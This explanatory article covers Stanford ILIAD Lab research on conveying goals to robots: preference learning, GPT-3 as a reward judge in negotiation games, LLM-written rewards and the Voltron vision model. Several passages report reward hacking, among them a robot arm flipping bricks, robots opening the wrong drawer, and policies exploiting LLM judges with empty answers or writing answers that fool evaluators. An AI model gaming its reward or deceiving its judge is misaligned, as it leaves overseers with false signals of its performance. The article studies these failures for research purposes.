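# Stanford ILIAD Lab's work on language models as reward functions and as grounding for robot learning

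## Why it is hard to tell a robot what you want, and what language adds

The Stanford Intelligent and Interactive Autonomous Systems Group, known as the ILIAD Lab, studies robots and software agents and describes its work as algorithms for agents that "safely and reliably interact with people". Dorsa Sadigh, an associate professor of computer science and electrical engineering, leads the lab. A person usually knows what a robot should do, but the robot's software needs that knowledge in a form it can compute with, and much of the lab's work addresses this problem. In three papers from 2023 and 2024, the lab and its partners used models trained on language to do part of this translation. The papers build on older ideas about reward and preference.

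### Rewards, policies and reward hacking

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (Popov, Heess and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot arm that has to pick up one Lego brick and stack it on another. Every 50 milliseconds, the arm's software reads the joint angles and speeds and the positions of the two bricks, then sets a speed for each of nine joints, six in the arm and three in the fingers. The policy is the learned rule that picks those speeds from those readings. The reward function is the rule that gives the agent a number for what it did. Each attempt lasts 150 steps, or 7.5 seconds, and training adjusts the policy to increase the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. Nobody shows the arm how to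 grip. The designer conveys the goal through the reward function, which therefore defines what the arm learns to pursue.

The obvious reward is 1 once the first brick sits on the second, and 0 until then. This matches the goal, but an arm that began every attempt with both bricks on the table never learned the full task from it, because random movements almost never produce a stack and so the arm had no reward to learn from. The simple reward was enough when Popov and colleagues instead started attempts at points along the successful runs of an already trained arm. They also tried rewarding partial progress, with 0.125 for bringing the fingers to the first brick, 0.25 for lifting it three centimetres, and 1 for the finished stack. These steps were still too coarse when every attempt began with both bricks on the table. The arm mastered the task from there only after the researchers added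 terms that grew smoothly as the fingers neared the brick and the brick neared its target.

Rewards for partial progress are proxy rewards, signals that stand in for what the person wants and may differ from it. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a version of the Lego task in which the reward depended on the height of the brick's bottom face. Turning the brick upside down raises that face and is much easier than picking the brick up and placing it, so the arm learned to do that instead. This is reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on the proxy reward without doing what the person wanted.

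The learning algorithm worked as it should and found an easy way to score. Krakovna and colleagues argue that a better algorithm can find intricate loopholes that a weaker one would miss, so a slightly wrong reward function may become more of a problem as RL improves.

### Three ways to convey a goal

The most direct way to tell a robot what you want is to write the reward by hand, but this takes a lot of work, as the Lego task shows. In a 2019 account of work by Sadigh's group, the Stanford AI Lab describes the usual practice as trial and error and gives the example of a simulated car that earned reward for speed and drove in tight circles. The designer has to foresee every situation the robot may meet, which gets harder as the robot and its tasks grow more complex. For some goals, it is unclear what to write. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) mention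 a negotiating agent that should be "versatile". Most people could recognise versatile bargaining when they saw it, but it is hard to express as a formula.

A person can instead demonstrate the task. In imitation learning, the robot trains a policy to copy the demonstrations; in inverse reinforcement learning, an algorithm infers a reward function that would explain them. Both methods depend on good demonstrations, which are hard to give with a robot arm because a joystick has fewer independent directions of movement than the arm has joints. In experiments the Stanford AI Lab describes, an experienced robot user produced a choppy path that stopped short of the target. One arm that learned from poor demonstrations gave so much weight to avoiding an obstacle that it made no attempt to reach its goal.

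Even a skilful demonstration can teach a robot the wrong thing. Erdem Bıyık, then a graduate student in the lab, pointed out in the Stanford News article *Stanford researchers teach robots what humans want* (2019) that people want autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves do.

In the remaining option, the robot shows two ways of doing something and the person picks the better one, which requires neither a formula nor skill with a joystick. The answers tend to be accurate, but a full demonstration, though noisier, provides much more information than a single answer, which Sadigh put at "at most, one bit" in the same article. A method that relies on comparisons therefore has to ask many questions or choose them well.

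### The 2017 preference method

*Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to learn what a person wants by asking well-chosen questions. For each question, the person sees two trajectories, such as two ways for a car to drive near another car, and says which they prefer. The system infers a reward function for that person from their answers. Sadigh and colleagues published the method from the University of California, Berkeley, and the Stanford lab then spent several years extending it.

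To make this tractable, the method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of features that the designer has chosen beforehand. In the notation of Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, who restate the method, the reward of a trajectory ξ is

R(ξ) = w · φ(ξ)

where φ(ξ) lists the trajectory's feature values and w lists how much the person cares about each. For driving, Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives such features as speed, distance from the road's edges and from the lane's centre, alignment with the road, and closeness to other cars. The designer fixes φ. The only unknown is w, and the system keeps a probability distribution over its possible values.

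Each answer shifts that distribution. People are not perfectly consistent, so the method treats a choice as probabilistic. The chance that a person with weights w prefers A to B is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w · (φ(A) − φ(B))))

which is one half when the two rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Suppose, to take made-up numbers, that there are two features, speed and closeness to other cars, and two equally probable sets of weights. A hasty person has weights 0.8 and −0.2, a cautious one 0.2 and −0.8. Trajectory A is faster than B by 0.5 and closer to traffic by 1. For the hasty person A is then worth 0.2 more than B, and for the cautious person 0.7 less. The formula gives the hasty person a 45 percent chance of choosing B and the cautious person a 67 percent chance. If the user picks B, the probability that the user is the cautious type rises from 50 to about 60 percent.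 That is a modest gain from one question, and a real problem has more features and a continuous range of weights.

Asking a question wastes the person's time if the system can already predict the answer, so the choice of question matters. For each possible pair of trajectories, the method estimates how much of the remaining distribution each answer would rule out and takes the smaller amount. It then asks about the pair for which that amount is largest. In simulated driving, Sadigh and colleagues found that this approached the true weights faster than methods that did not select their questions or did not construct new trajectories for them. They also tried the method with real people.

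Finding a good question takes time, though, and the person has to wait. With the early method, the wait was up to three minutes per question, according to Stanford News. Bıyık and Sadigh's paper describes generating questions in batches, which made the process 15 to 50 times faster but required more questions overall, because answers to questions in a batch can't be used to choose the others in it. In 2019 the group started from a demonstration and refined the result with comparisons, and about 80 percent of people preferred the resulting behaviour to that of a robot trained on demonstrations alone. Each question still took roughly 45 seconds to generate, according to the Stanford AI Lab, and one participant found it hard to understand what the comparison questions meant.

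Faster computation does not remove the assumption that the features are fixed. If a passenger cares about how abruptly the car brakes and the designer left braking off the list, the learned reward will have no term for it, however many questions the passenger answers. Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, note that designers typically code the features by hand and that a poor set leads to inaccurate models of what people prefer. They had a neural network learn an additional feature from the comparisons themselves, which improved predictions in a driving scenario. The basic method, however, only shifts the difficulty of writing a reward by hand to deciding in advance which features could matter.

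Rewards learned from data can also be hacked. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle one of several drawers. The reward came from Robometer, a learned model that scores camera images against an instruction. Success rose from 17.2 to 27.4 percent, but failures in which the robot opened a different drawer also rose, from 14.1 to 25.0 percent, which the success rate alone would not reveal. Most failed attempts achieve little and score low, but opening the wrong drawer looks like progress and scores well, so training reinforced it along with real success. When the reward came from the simulator's own measure of task completion, success rose and wrong-drawer failures barely changed. On a physical arm, training with Robometer also increased wrong-drawer failures, from 8.3 to 24.2 percent of trials.

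### What text-trained models add

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and answers a written prompt with text. A vision-language model (VLM) takes images or video together with text and also answers in text. The easiest way to give either one a new task is to describe it in the prompt, with a few examples (few-shot prompting) or none (zero-shot prompting). Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on data for a particular purpose. Robots also depend on visual representations, which are lists of numbers that a vision model produces from camera images. Other parts of the software, such as the policy, use these lists instead of the raw pixels.

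These models are attractive because they start with some relevant knowledge. The 2017 method starts with almost no information about its user's preferences and has to learn them all through questions. An LLM has been trained on a vast amount of writing in which people bargain, complain, praise one another and explain what they find fair. Kwon and colleagues call what it retains from this "commonsense priors about human behavior", and expect that a user could therefore convey an objective with a handful of examples or a short description. People can also tell by looking that a glass cup is more fragile than a plastic bottle, because they know about similar things, and a model trained on images and text may have picked up some of that knowledge too.

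A language model's prior is still a guess about what a particular user wants. The model may have a reasonable general notion of a versatile negotiator but miss what this user means by it. Kwon and colleagues leave open how much work the prompt needs before a model reliably infers the user's intent. But the user has less to supply and can supply it in words. Sadigh's lecture slides, *Interactive Learning in the Era of Large Models*, therefore place LLMs beside people as a second source to query about human preferences.

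Each of the lab's three papers uses language differently. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, an LLM evaluates an agent's behaviour from a description, and that evaluation becomes the reward. Minae Kwon, Sang Michael Xie and Sadigh wrote the paper at Stanford with Kalesha Bullard of DeepMind.

In *Language-Driven Representation Learning for Robotics*, Karamcheti, Nair and colleagues (2023) use language to supervise vision. Recordings of robots are scarce and expensive, but videos of people doing everyday things are easier to get. Their system, Voltron, learns a visual representation for robots from these videos and their captions. The collaborators included Percy Liang and Chelsea Finn of Stanford and Thomas Kollar of the Toyota Research Institute.

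In *Physically Grounded Vision-Language Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2023), Gao, Sarkar and colleagues from Stanford, Google DeepMind and Princeton University use language to pass information about objects between two models. An LLM that plans a robot's actions queries a VLM about the objects in front of the robot, for example whether a cup is fragile or already has water in it. The researchers fine-tuned the VLM for this on annotations of household objects.

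Only the first of these systems produces a reward, and its experiments involved no robot. Its agents played short economic games and negotiated over books, hats and balls. The other two ran on physical arms, and language helps those robots perceive what is in front of them, but their goals still come from demonstrations or instructions. Voltron's arm learned its tasks from demonstrations paired with instructions, and the planner that consults the VLM receives its task in writing from a person.

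## A language model's yes or no as the reward

In Kwon and colleagues' system, the user writes down what they want once, before training starts, and an LLM then judges the agent's behaviour against it. The LLM was OpenAI's GPT-3, version text-davinci-002. The researchers did not fine-tune it, so the prompt was its only source of information about the user.

### The loop

Each prompt has four parts. The first describes the task. The second comes from the user and is either a few examples of good and bad behaviour or a phrase naming the objective. The third describes the latest episode (one complete round of the task). A small hand-written parser, f, produces this description by converting the agent's states and actions into text. The fourth is the question of whether the episode met the user's objective.

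In the negotiation game DealOrNoDeal, for example, an agent called Alice bargains with a partner called Bob over books, hats and balls. For a user who wants a versatile negotiator, the prompt contains a description of the game and three earlier negotiations, each labelled yes or no with a short reason. The negotiation Alice has just finished follows, with a question about whether she was versatile. A second parser, g, searches the LLM's reply for "Yes" or "No" and converts it to 1 or 0. If it finds neither, the system skips the episode. The RL algorithm adjusts Alice's policy to make rewarded behaviour more likely, and Alice negotiates again.

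The method changes only the source of the reward, so the training loop works with any RL algorithm. Unlike the 2017 preference method, it doesn't need a list of features and requires no user input once training has begun.

### A worked example

In the game Chicken, two players each choose one of two actions, so there are four possible outcomes. Kwon and colleagues used the payoffs below and asked GPT-3 which outcomes satisfied each of four well-known objectives.

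| Outcome | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Objectives satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 | Total welfare, equality, Rawlsian fairness, Pareto-optimality |
| B | 1 | 3 | Total welfare, Pareto-optimality |
| C | 3 | 1 | Total welfare, Pareto-optimality |
| D | 0 | 0 | Equality |

Outcomes A, B and C maximize total welfare, the sum of the two players' payoffs, which is 4 in each. A and D satisfy equality because both players get the same payoff, though in D that payoff is zero. Only A satisfies Rawlsian fairness, which maximizes the payoff of the worse-off player. That player gets 2 in A, 1 in B and C, and 0 in D. A, B and C are also Pareto-optimal, meaning that neither player can gain without the other losing. D is not, since both players would gain by moving to any of the other outcomes.

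A wrong yes from GPT-3 can teach the agent the wrong behaviour, while a missed yes only narrows its options. Suppose outcomes A, B and C are Pareto-optimal, but GPT-3 names only A. The agent in this experiment picks one of four outcomes and receives a reward of 1 or 0, so it learns by trial and error to pick A. It still meets the objective, because A is Pareto-optimal. If GPT-3 had instead named A and D, both would earn a reward of 1, and the agent might settle on D, which is not Pareto-optimal.

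### Results in three games

Chicken was one of four such matrix games, along with Battle of the Sexes, Stag Hunt and the Prisoner's Dilemma. The prompts contained no examples and asked GPT-3 to define the objective and reason step by step. For comparison, the researchers used a prompt that stated no objective and only asked which options the players should select.

In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. The agent played the second player for users who rejected offers below different thresholds, such as 30 or 60 percent. The user's part of the prompt contained either ten labelled examples or a single example with an explanation.

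DealOrNoDeal was the longest task, with up to 100 turns per negotiation. Alice and Bob exchanged coded moves such as "propose" and "insist" rather than free text. The researchers defined four styles for Alice: a versatile Alice never repeats a proposal, a stubborn one keeps repeating the same one, a competitive one gets more points than Bob, and a push-over gets fewer. GPT-3 saw examples of each style but not these definitions. In this game and the Ultimatum Game, the baseline was a small neural network trained by supervised learning to predict the labels from the same examples.

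Labelling accuracy measures how often the reward signal matched the researchers' own definition of the objective. Agent accuracy measures how often the trained agent's behaviour did. The averages over all objectives were:

| Game | Baseline | Labels, LLM | Labels, baseline | Agent, LLM | Agent, baseline | Agent, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum Game | Supervised learning | 0.91 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
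| Matrix games | LLM with no stated objective | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| DealOrNoDeal | Supervised learning | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.84 |

In the matrix games, as in the Chicken example, agents were far more accurate than their labels. In DealOrNoDeal, the agents were less accurate than their labels, but the task was hard to learn, since even agents trained on the true reward reached an accuracy of only 0.84. The styles still differed, with competitive agents finishing about 2.9 points ahead of Bob on average and push-overs about 3 points behind.

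Labelling accuracy can be a poor guide to how well the agent performs. For the versatile style, the supervised network matched GPT-3's accuracy approximately by answering no 96 percent of the time, though only about 70 percent of the negotiations were not versatile. An agent that almost never gets a reward has little to learn from, and this one performed much worse than the agent trained with GPT-3. Kwon and colleagues also tried GPT-2, a much smaller LLM. Its labels were on average 24 points more accurate than the supervised network's, but its agents performed slightly worse.

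### How strong the evidence is

The supervised network was at a disadvantage because it took only structured data as input, while GPT-3 could read a sentence explaining why an example was good or bad. With ten unexplained examples in the Ultimatum Game, the two did about equally well. GPT-3 did better when each had a single example and GPT-3 also had an explanation. Without the explanation, GPT-3's labelling accuracy fell by about 32 points, more than its 24-point lead in the table. Much of that lead therefore seems to come from the explanation rather than from any special skill at learning from one example.

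This is still useful in practice because a user can write a sentence more easily than label a dataset. In DealOrNoDeal, GPT-3 had three labelled examples, and the network needed hundreds more to match its performance.

GPT-3's success in the matrix games may also have come partly from familiarity with them. These games appear in many textbooks, usually with the same payoffs for the same actions. When the researchers shuffled the payoffs among the actions, GPT-3's average lead over the prompt with no objective fell from 48 to 36 points.

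The researchers also converted GPT-3's matrix-game answers into labels by hand, because its free-form reasoning varied too much for a program to read. A person can do this for a few games with four outcomes each, but not for a long training run. In both the matrix games and the Ultimatum Game, GPT-3 produced its labels in batches, and the researchers saved them to use as rewards. DealOrNoDeal is therefore the main test of the full loop, in which an LLM judges new behaviour as the agent produces it.

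All these scores depend on objectives that the researchers defined themselves. To test whether the method could capture other people's objectives, they ran a pilot with ten users. Each user named a style, such as "polite" or "ambitious", then picked three sample negotiations, marked each as showing the style or not, and explained why. The researchers trained one agent on these answers and another on the same answers with every yes and no swapped. The users then watched both agents negotiate and rated how well each matched their style, from 1 to 5. The first agent averaged 3.72 and the second 1.56.

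The large gap shows that the user's answers steer the agent, but the pilot compared only opposite styles. Someone who asked for a polite negotiator would probably prefer an ordinary negotiator to an agent trained to be impolite. A comparison with an agent trained for no particular style would have shown how much the personal examples added. The researchers already had such an agent and had used it to generate the sample negotiations.

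### Yes or no, or degrees of progress

A binary reward gives a nearly versatile negotiation the same 0 as one that isn't versatile at all. Kwon and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest using the probabilities that the LLM assigns to its possible answers as a finer signal.

*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley, but outside Sadigh's lab, tested how much the type of reward matters for robots. The researchers fine-tuned a VLM to predict either success (0 or 1), progress on a continuous scale, or progress in five levels from videos of a simulated robot arm. They used each type of prediction as the reward for improving the arm's policy on three tasks. Both progress scores worked nearly as well as the simulator's true reward, while the learned success label did significantly worse.

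The simulator's true reward was also a yes or no, so a binary reward can evidently be good enough when it is correct. The problem is therefore learning to predict it. One plausible reason this is hard is that a small misjudgement shifts a progress score by one level but changes a success label from 0 to 1.

For physical robots, Lee and colleagues trained a general reward model, RoboReward 8B, on about 45,000 scored episodes. Most existing robot recordings show successes, so they created failures by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not carried out or by cutting the video short. The model then scored a real robot arm's attempts from 1 to 5 as each one ended, on two tasks in settings that were not in its training data.

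| Source of reward | Toy monkey moved onto a towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| None (policy before RL) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 is a Google DeepMind model trained to reason about robots. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 80 and 90 percent is only two trials. The person gave only a 1 for success or a 0 for failure, and still did best. Finer scores help a learned judge, but here they did not make up for its mistakes.

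### How much the wording matters

Users have to put the objective into words, and they might word the same objective differently. Kwon and colleagues tested how changes to the prompt affect GPT-3's labels, but only for the stubborn style in one negotiation game. The labels were 97 percent accurate with the original prompt, 91 percent with synonyms for "stubborn", including the rare word "froward", and 93 percent with different example negotiations. Accuracy averaged 79 percent when they changed or removed the explanations. Every variant beat the supervised network, which was 58 percent accurate.

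Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, ran a much larger test on VLMs that score robot videos. For each video, they changed only the instruction. In one case, both instructions told the robot to put a radish in a pink bowl, but one began with "Pick radish" and the other with "After picking radish". The same model scored the video 1 (a clear failure) under one wording and 5 (a complete success) under the other.

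The benchmark has 2,390 robot videos and 21,673 paraphrases, which three language models screened for changes in meaning. Jeung and colleagues counted how often a video received a failing score (1 or 2) under one wording and a passing score (4 or 5) under another. The hardest paraphrases turned a description of an action into a description of the end state, or the reverse. With these, GPT-5.1 gave such conflicting scores on 30 percent of videos and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 61 percent. The two RoboReward models did so on 9 and 11 percent, although they are smaller than most of the general-purpose models in the test.

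General progress in AI may not fix this by itself. In the two model families where the researchers compared sizes, larger models tended to contradict themselves more, and step-by-step reasoning helped some models and hurt others. Averaging scores over several paraphrases reduced the problem, as did training a model to give the same score whatever the wording. That training cut contradictions in one small VLM from 20 to 6 percent on the hardest rewrites.

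Kwon and colleagues keep the prompt fixed throughout training, so the agent would not get contradictory rewards from changes in wording. But two users who want the same thing could end up with different agents because they worded their prompts differently, and neither would easily notice.

### Judges that an agent can exploit

An LLM judge that is right 90 percent of the time on a fixed set of examples may do worse during training, because the agent's behaviour shifts towards whatever the judge rewards. For example, Luo and colleagues trained robots to open drawers, and the robots' behaviour shifted towards the wrong drawer. The judge's most important mistakes are incorrect "yes" answers, as in the Chicken example.

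*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) studied which of these mistakes a policy learns to exploit. The researchers trained a small language model to solve mathematics problems, using only an LLM judge's verdicts as the reward. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no real content. For each type of empty answer, they multiplied how often the untrained policy produced it by how often the judge accepted it. If 2 percent of a policy's answers are of one type and the judge accepts 60 percent of those, it rewards about three such answers in a training step of 256. Policies learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the type with the highest product took hold first. The judge's error rate alone predicted the right type in only six of those runs.

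High overall accuracy did not prevent the policy from exploiting a judge. On hard problems, the policy exploited a judge with 98 percent accuracy in all three runs, but exploited one with 93 percent accuracy in only one run. The first judge was more likely to accept the empty answers that the policy was producing. Exploitation happened only on hard problems, where correct answers are rare and a wrong yes may be the only reward available. Lyu and colleagues had to plant the empty answers in the policy's earlier training to see this effect. Without this step, the small model did not exploit the judge within 300 steps of training.

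A stronger judge can be fooled too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained language models on open-ended requests with no answer to check against. When the judge scored without reasoning first, its scores rose during training while those from a more capable reference model fell. When the judge reasoned first, the reference model's scores rose as well, but only because the trained models had learned to write answers that fooled both the judge and the reference model.

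Kwon and colleagues' experiments could hardly have revealed this problem, because Alice had only five kinds of move and trained on 250 negotiation set-ups. By comparison, each of Lyu and colleagues' policies wrote 76,800 free-text answers. The good results in DealOrNoDeal show that GPT-3's labels were accurate enough for short training of an agent with few options, but they don't show what a more capable agent would do with the same judge.

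### Letting the LLM propose the reward

Sadigh has since worked on two designs in which the LLM helps write the reward instead of grading each attempt. The first is *Language to Rewards for Robotic Skill Synthesis* (2023), a Google DeepMind project that Sadigh co-authored. In it, Yu, Gileadi and colleagues had GPT-4 translate an instruction into the settings of a reward function. They point out that grading every attempt, as Kwon and colleagues do, takes many LLM queries during training.

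The translation has two stages. GPT-4 first expands an instruction such as "sit down" into a detailed description of the motion, following a template. It then writes code that sets the parameters of a reward with the form

R = −Σ wᵢ · n(rᵢ)

where each rᵢ measures how far the robot is from some target, n turns that distance into a penalty, and the weight wᵢ determines how much it counts. For body height, rᵢ is the current height minus the desired height, and GPT-4 chooses the desired height and the weight. A motion optimiser called MuJoCo MPC then repeatedly plans a short sequence of actions that maximises this reward, carries out the first and plans again. No policy has to be trained, so the user can watch the result and correct it in words. In one demonstration, four instructions took a simulated four-legged robot from standing up to a moonwalk.

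The method solved 90 percent of 17 simulated tasks, compared with 50 percent when the LLM wrote code that called ready-made skills. Without the first stage, GPT-4 often rewarded an open drawer but not moving the hand to the handle. The Lego arm had much the same difficulty when it was rewarded only for the finished stack. Yu and colleagues also showed pushing and grasping on a real arm, after adding a term to keep its movements steady.

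The LLM can only adjust terms that engineers have already written, so this design has the same weakness as the 2017 method, whose features were fixed. It also struggles with goals that are hard to describe, such as Yu and colleagues' example, "walk gracefully". A user may recognise a graceful walk without knowing which speed or gait produces it.

*Efficiently Generating Expressive Quadruped Behaviors via Language-Guided Preference Learning* (Clark, Hejna and Sadigh, 2025) addresses this by bringing back human comparisons. The robot, Pupper, is a small four-legged machine. Five numbers specify how it should move: its speed, the tilt of its body, and one number for each of three gaits. The researchers first train a policy that can follow any setting of these numbers. When a user asks for a "happy" walk, GPT-4 proposes four settings, the robot demonstrates each, and the user ranks them. The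 system then fits the five numbers to the ranking, using the same kind of probability formula as the 2017 method, and the robot can use them without retraining.

GPT-4 makes the first candidates worth comparing, because four random walks may all be far from happy, and ranking them would then give little information. In simulation, with rankings computed from an expert's target settings, the average squared error was 0.223 for the combined method, 0.455 for rankings of random candidates and 0.821 for GPT-4 alone. In a study with 11 people who watched videos, and another with five who gave the feedback themselves, participants preferred the combined method about 76 percent of the time. Both studies were small, and Clark and colleagues expect the method to need more feedback as the list of numbers grows.

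They also had GPT-4 rank its own candidates, which made the LLM the judge again. Viewers rated the resulting walks 3.90 out of 7 for how well they matched the intended emotion, compared with 5.46 for the combined method and 4.33 when GPT-4 chose the settings itself.

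## Voltron: using captions to train a robot's vision

In Kwon and colleagues' games, a parser described each episode in text, so the agents didn't need vision. A robot arm has to work from camera images, and a few dozen demonstrations are too few to teach a policy both what to do and how to interpret an image. A common solution is to train a vision model on other data first, freeze it, and then train a small policy on its representations. Voltron is such a model, and the captions on its training videos influence which information its representations keep.

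### Spatial detail or meaning

Voltron builds on two earlier models with different training methods. Radosavovic, Xiao and colleagues (2022) describe the first, MVP, in *Real-World Robot Learning with Masked Visual Pre-training*. They collected 4.5 million images, hid 75 percent of each one and trained the model to reconstruct the hidden parts. Reconstruction requires information about edges, textures and positions, but a model can do it fairly well without representing what an object is called or what someone is doing with it.

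The second model, R3M (Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues, 2022), learns by contrasting examples. It was trained on Ego4D, which has more than 3,500 hours of video of everyday activities with short descriptions. The model learns to give similar representations to frames close together in time, and dissimilar ones to frames that are far apart or from different videos. A second part of the model scores how well the change since the start of a clip matches the description. It learns to give higher scores as the clip progresses and lower scores when the description belongs to another clip. The model therefore has to represent what is happening, but it can discard an object's exact outline.

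Researchers had tested both models mainly on learning from demonstrations. Karamcheti and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on R3M, tried them on a wider range of robot problems and found opposite weaknesses. MVP was good at finding places to grip an object but poor at finding the object that a phrase described. R3M was better at finding the described object but much worse at finding places to grip.

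### How the training works

Voltron's training data is Something-Something-v2, a set of about 168,000 short captioned clips of people handling objects. For each example, the software cuts a video frame into 16-by-16-pixel patches and hides most of them. With MVP's image size of 224 by 224 pixels and masking ratio of 75 percent, a frame has 14 × 14 = 196 patches, and 49 stay visible.

Three networks then process the example. The encoder, E, turns the visible patches into lists of numbers, and can also take the caption as input. The image reconstructor, R, predicts the hidden patches from E's output, and the caption generator, G, predicts the caption word by word from the same output. R and G mainly serve to train E, which is the part the robot uses.

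A weighted coin flip decides what happens to the caption. With probability α it comes up z = 1 and the caption is a target for G to predict. Otherwise z = 0 and the caption is an input to E. The loss, which training tries to make small, is

z = 0: MSE(hidden, R(E(visible, caption)))

z = 1: MSE(hidden, R(E(visible, blank))) + NLL(caption, G(E(visible, blank)))

MSE is the mean squared error between the predicted and actual pixel values. NLL, the negative log-likelihood, is large when G gives the real caption a low probability. The caption can't be both input and target in the same example, because the encoder could then pass the words straight through to the generator and learn nothing from the image.

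A caption can also help with reconstruction, and with tasks that involve no language, because it narrows down what an image could show. Karamcheti and colleagues give the example of a black, curved object above a wooden surface, which could be the side of a bowl, the handle of a briefcase or the arm of a chair. Without a caption, the encoder has to allow for all of them. If the caption mentions lifting a black coffee mug, the encoder can use its limited capacity for details the caption leaves out, such as the mug's edges and where the hand holds it.

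In line with this, reconstruction error fell faster with captions and ended lower. This is weak evidence on its own, because a caption describes part of what is hidden and should reduce the error anyway. Tests on robot problems are more informative.

The researchers trained three versions:

| Version | Frames per example | α | Role of the caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cond | 1 | 0 | Always an input |
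| Dual | 2 | 0 | Always an input |
| Gen | 2 | 0.5 | Input or target, with equal probability |

The two-frame versions take one frame from the first fifth of a clip and another from later, so that they can learn about change. The software hides the same patches in both frames so that the model can't copy a hidden patch from the other frame. The researchers did not train a version with α = 1. In short trials, α = 0.75 already hurt performance on control tasks.

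### Gripping, finding and moving things

For a fair comparison, Karamcheti and colleagues retrained MVP and R3M on the same video frames as Voltron, using networks of the same size (about 22 million parameters). They then froze each model and trained only a small network on top of it for each problem.

In the first test, the small network marks where a suction gripper could take hold of objects in a cluttered bin. The score is the precision of its most confident choice. In the second, the network receives a photo of a cluttered scene and a phrase such as "the blue black pen on the front left of the orange can", and has to draw a box around the object described. The box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least a quarter of the total area the two boxes cover.

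The third test is imitation learning in a simulated kitchen. It has five tasks, such as opening a microwave, with a separate policy for each. All figures below are percentages, and the kitchen figures are success rates after ten demonstrations.

| Model | Gripping | Finding from a phrase | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| R3M, retrained | 40.4 | 63.3 | 14.7 |
| MVP, retrained | 72.9 | 49.6 | 26.7 |
| Voltron Cond | 85.2 | 89.4 | 27.3 |
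| Voltron Dual | not tested | not tested | 33.1 |
| Voltron Gen | not tested | not tested | 30.3 |
| MVP, original release (larger, more data) | 77.5 | 49.3 | 33.9 |
| Voltron Cond, larger | 90.0 | 90.8 | 30.8 |
| Voltron Dual, larger | not tested | not tested | 37.3 |

Voltron's lead is clearest in the first two tests. In gripping, even the small Cond model beat the original MVP, which had about four times as many parameters and far more training data. The comparison is less fair to R3M, which originally used a ResNet, a different type of network. The researchers could not get their gripping or phrase tests to work with ResNets, so R3M's scores there come from a version rebuilt on Voltron's type of network. In the kitchen, where they could test both, R3M's ResNet version was the strongest of the retrained baselines.

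The kitchen results are much closer. Cond beat the retrained MVP by less than one point, and a technical choice unrelated to captions made a far larger difference. The encoder produces a list of numbers for every patch, but a policy needs a single list for the whole image. MVP originally took this list from an extra slot that its training never directly supervised. Karamcheti and colleagues instead trained a small attention layer to weight the patches, and this alone raised the retrained MVP from 7.9 to 26.7 percent. They used the same layer for Voltron, so their comparison is fair, but comparing Voltron with MVP as first published would greatly overstate the benefit of captions.

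Success rates in the kitchen also stayed low. The best model in the table failed more than 60 percent of the time, so even with a better visual representation, ten demonstrations were not enough for reliable performance.

The fourth test used a physical arm at a desk. It had to close a drawer, throw away a bag of chips, discard used coffee pods, and move a mug to a purple or yellow plate. The researchers recorded 20 demonstrations of each task and had ChatGPT write varied instructions, holding some back for testing. The arm earned a quarter point each for reaching the object, interacting with it, transporting it and finishing the task. Voltron's models scored highest, followed by the retrained R3M. The arm often failed by swinging back and forth between the same two positions. On two of the tasks, the researchers also added distractions, including a cartoon playing on a tablet in the background,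 and the policies built on Voltron and MVP still performed well.

No version of Voltron was best at everything. Dual did best in the kitchen, but Gen and R3M did best with a simulated 24-joint hand that had to turn a pen or move a ball. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest that the kitchen tasks require spatial detail, such as which of several knobs to turn, while the hand works with one object against a plain background. Someone choosing a version for a new task would probably have to try more than one.

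### How much the captions contribute

To isolate the effect of language, the researchers trained a version of Cond without captions and left everything else the same. They also tested M3AE, a published alternative that learns to fill in hidden words in the caption and hidden patches in the image. These comparisons use a slightly different gripping score, the precision over the most confident 1 percent of choices. The kitchen policies had 25 demonstrations.

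| Training | Gripping | Finding from a phrase | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| With captions | 80.7 | 89.4 | 38.2 ± 5.1 |
| Without captions | 65.8 | 53.4 | 33.1 ± 4.8 |
| M3AE | 52.8 | 51.6 | 24.0 ± 4.2 |

The biggest drop, in finding objects from phrases, is also the least surprising. Without captions the encoder has never processed text, so the small network on top has to learn from scratch how words relate to images. The gripping result is better evidence for the researchers' explanation, because that test involves no language and the score still fell by 15 points. The five-point difference in the kitchen is within the margins of error.

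M3AE's poor results show that adding captions is not enough. Its error on the hidden words fell to almost nothing within the first 20 of 400 passes through the data, probably because the captions are short and predictable. After that, it could learn little more from the words.

The ablation covers only the one-frame model. Karamcheti and colleagues expected language to be especially useful for describing change, and the two-frame models did better in the kitchen. But that gain could come from the second frame alone. A two-frame model trained without captions would have separated the effect of the captions from that of the extra frame.

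### Scoring progress from video

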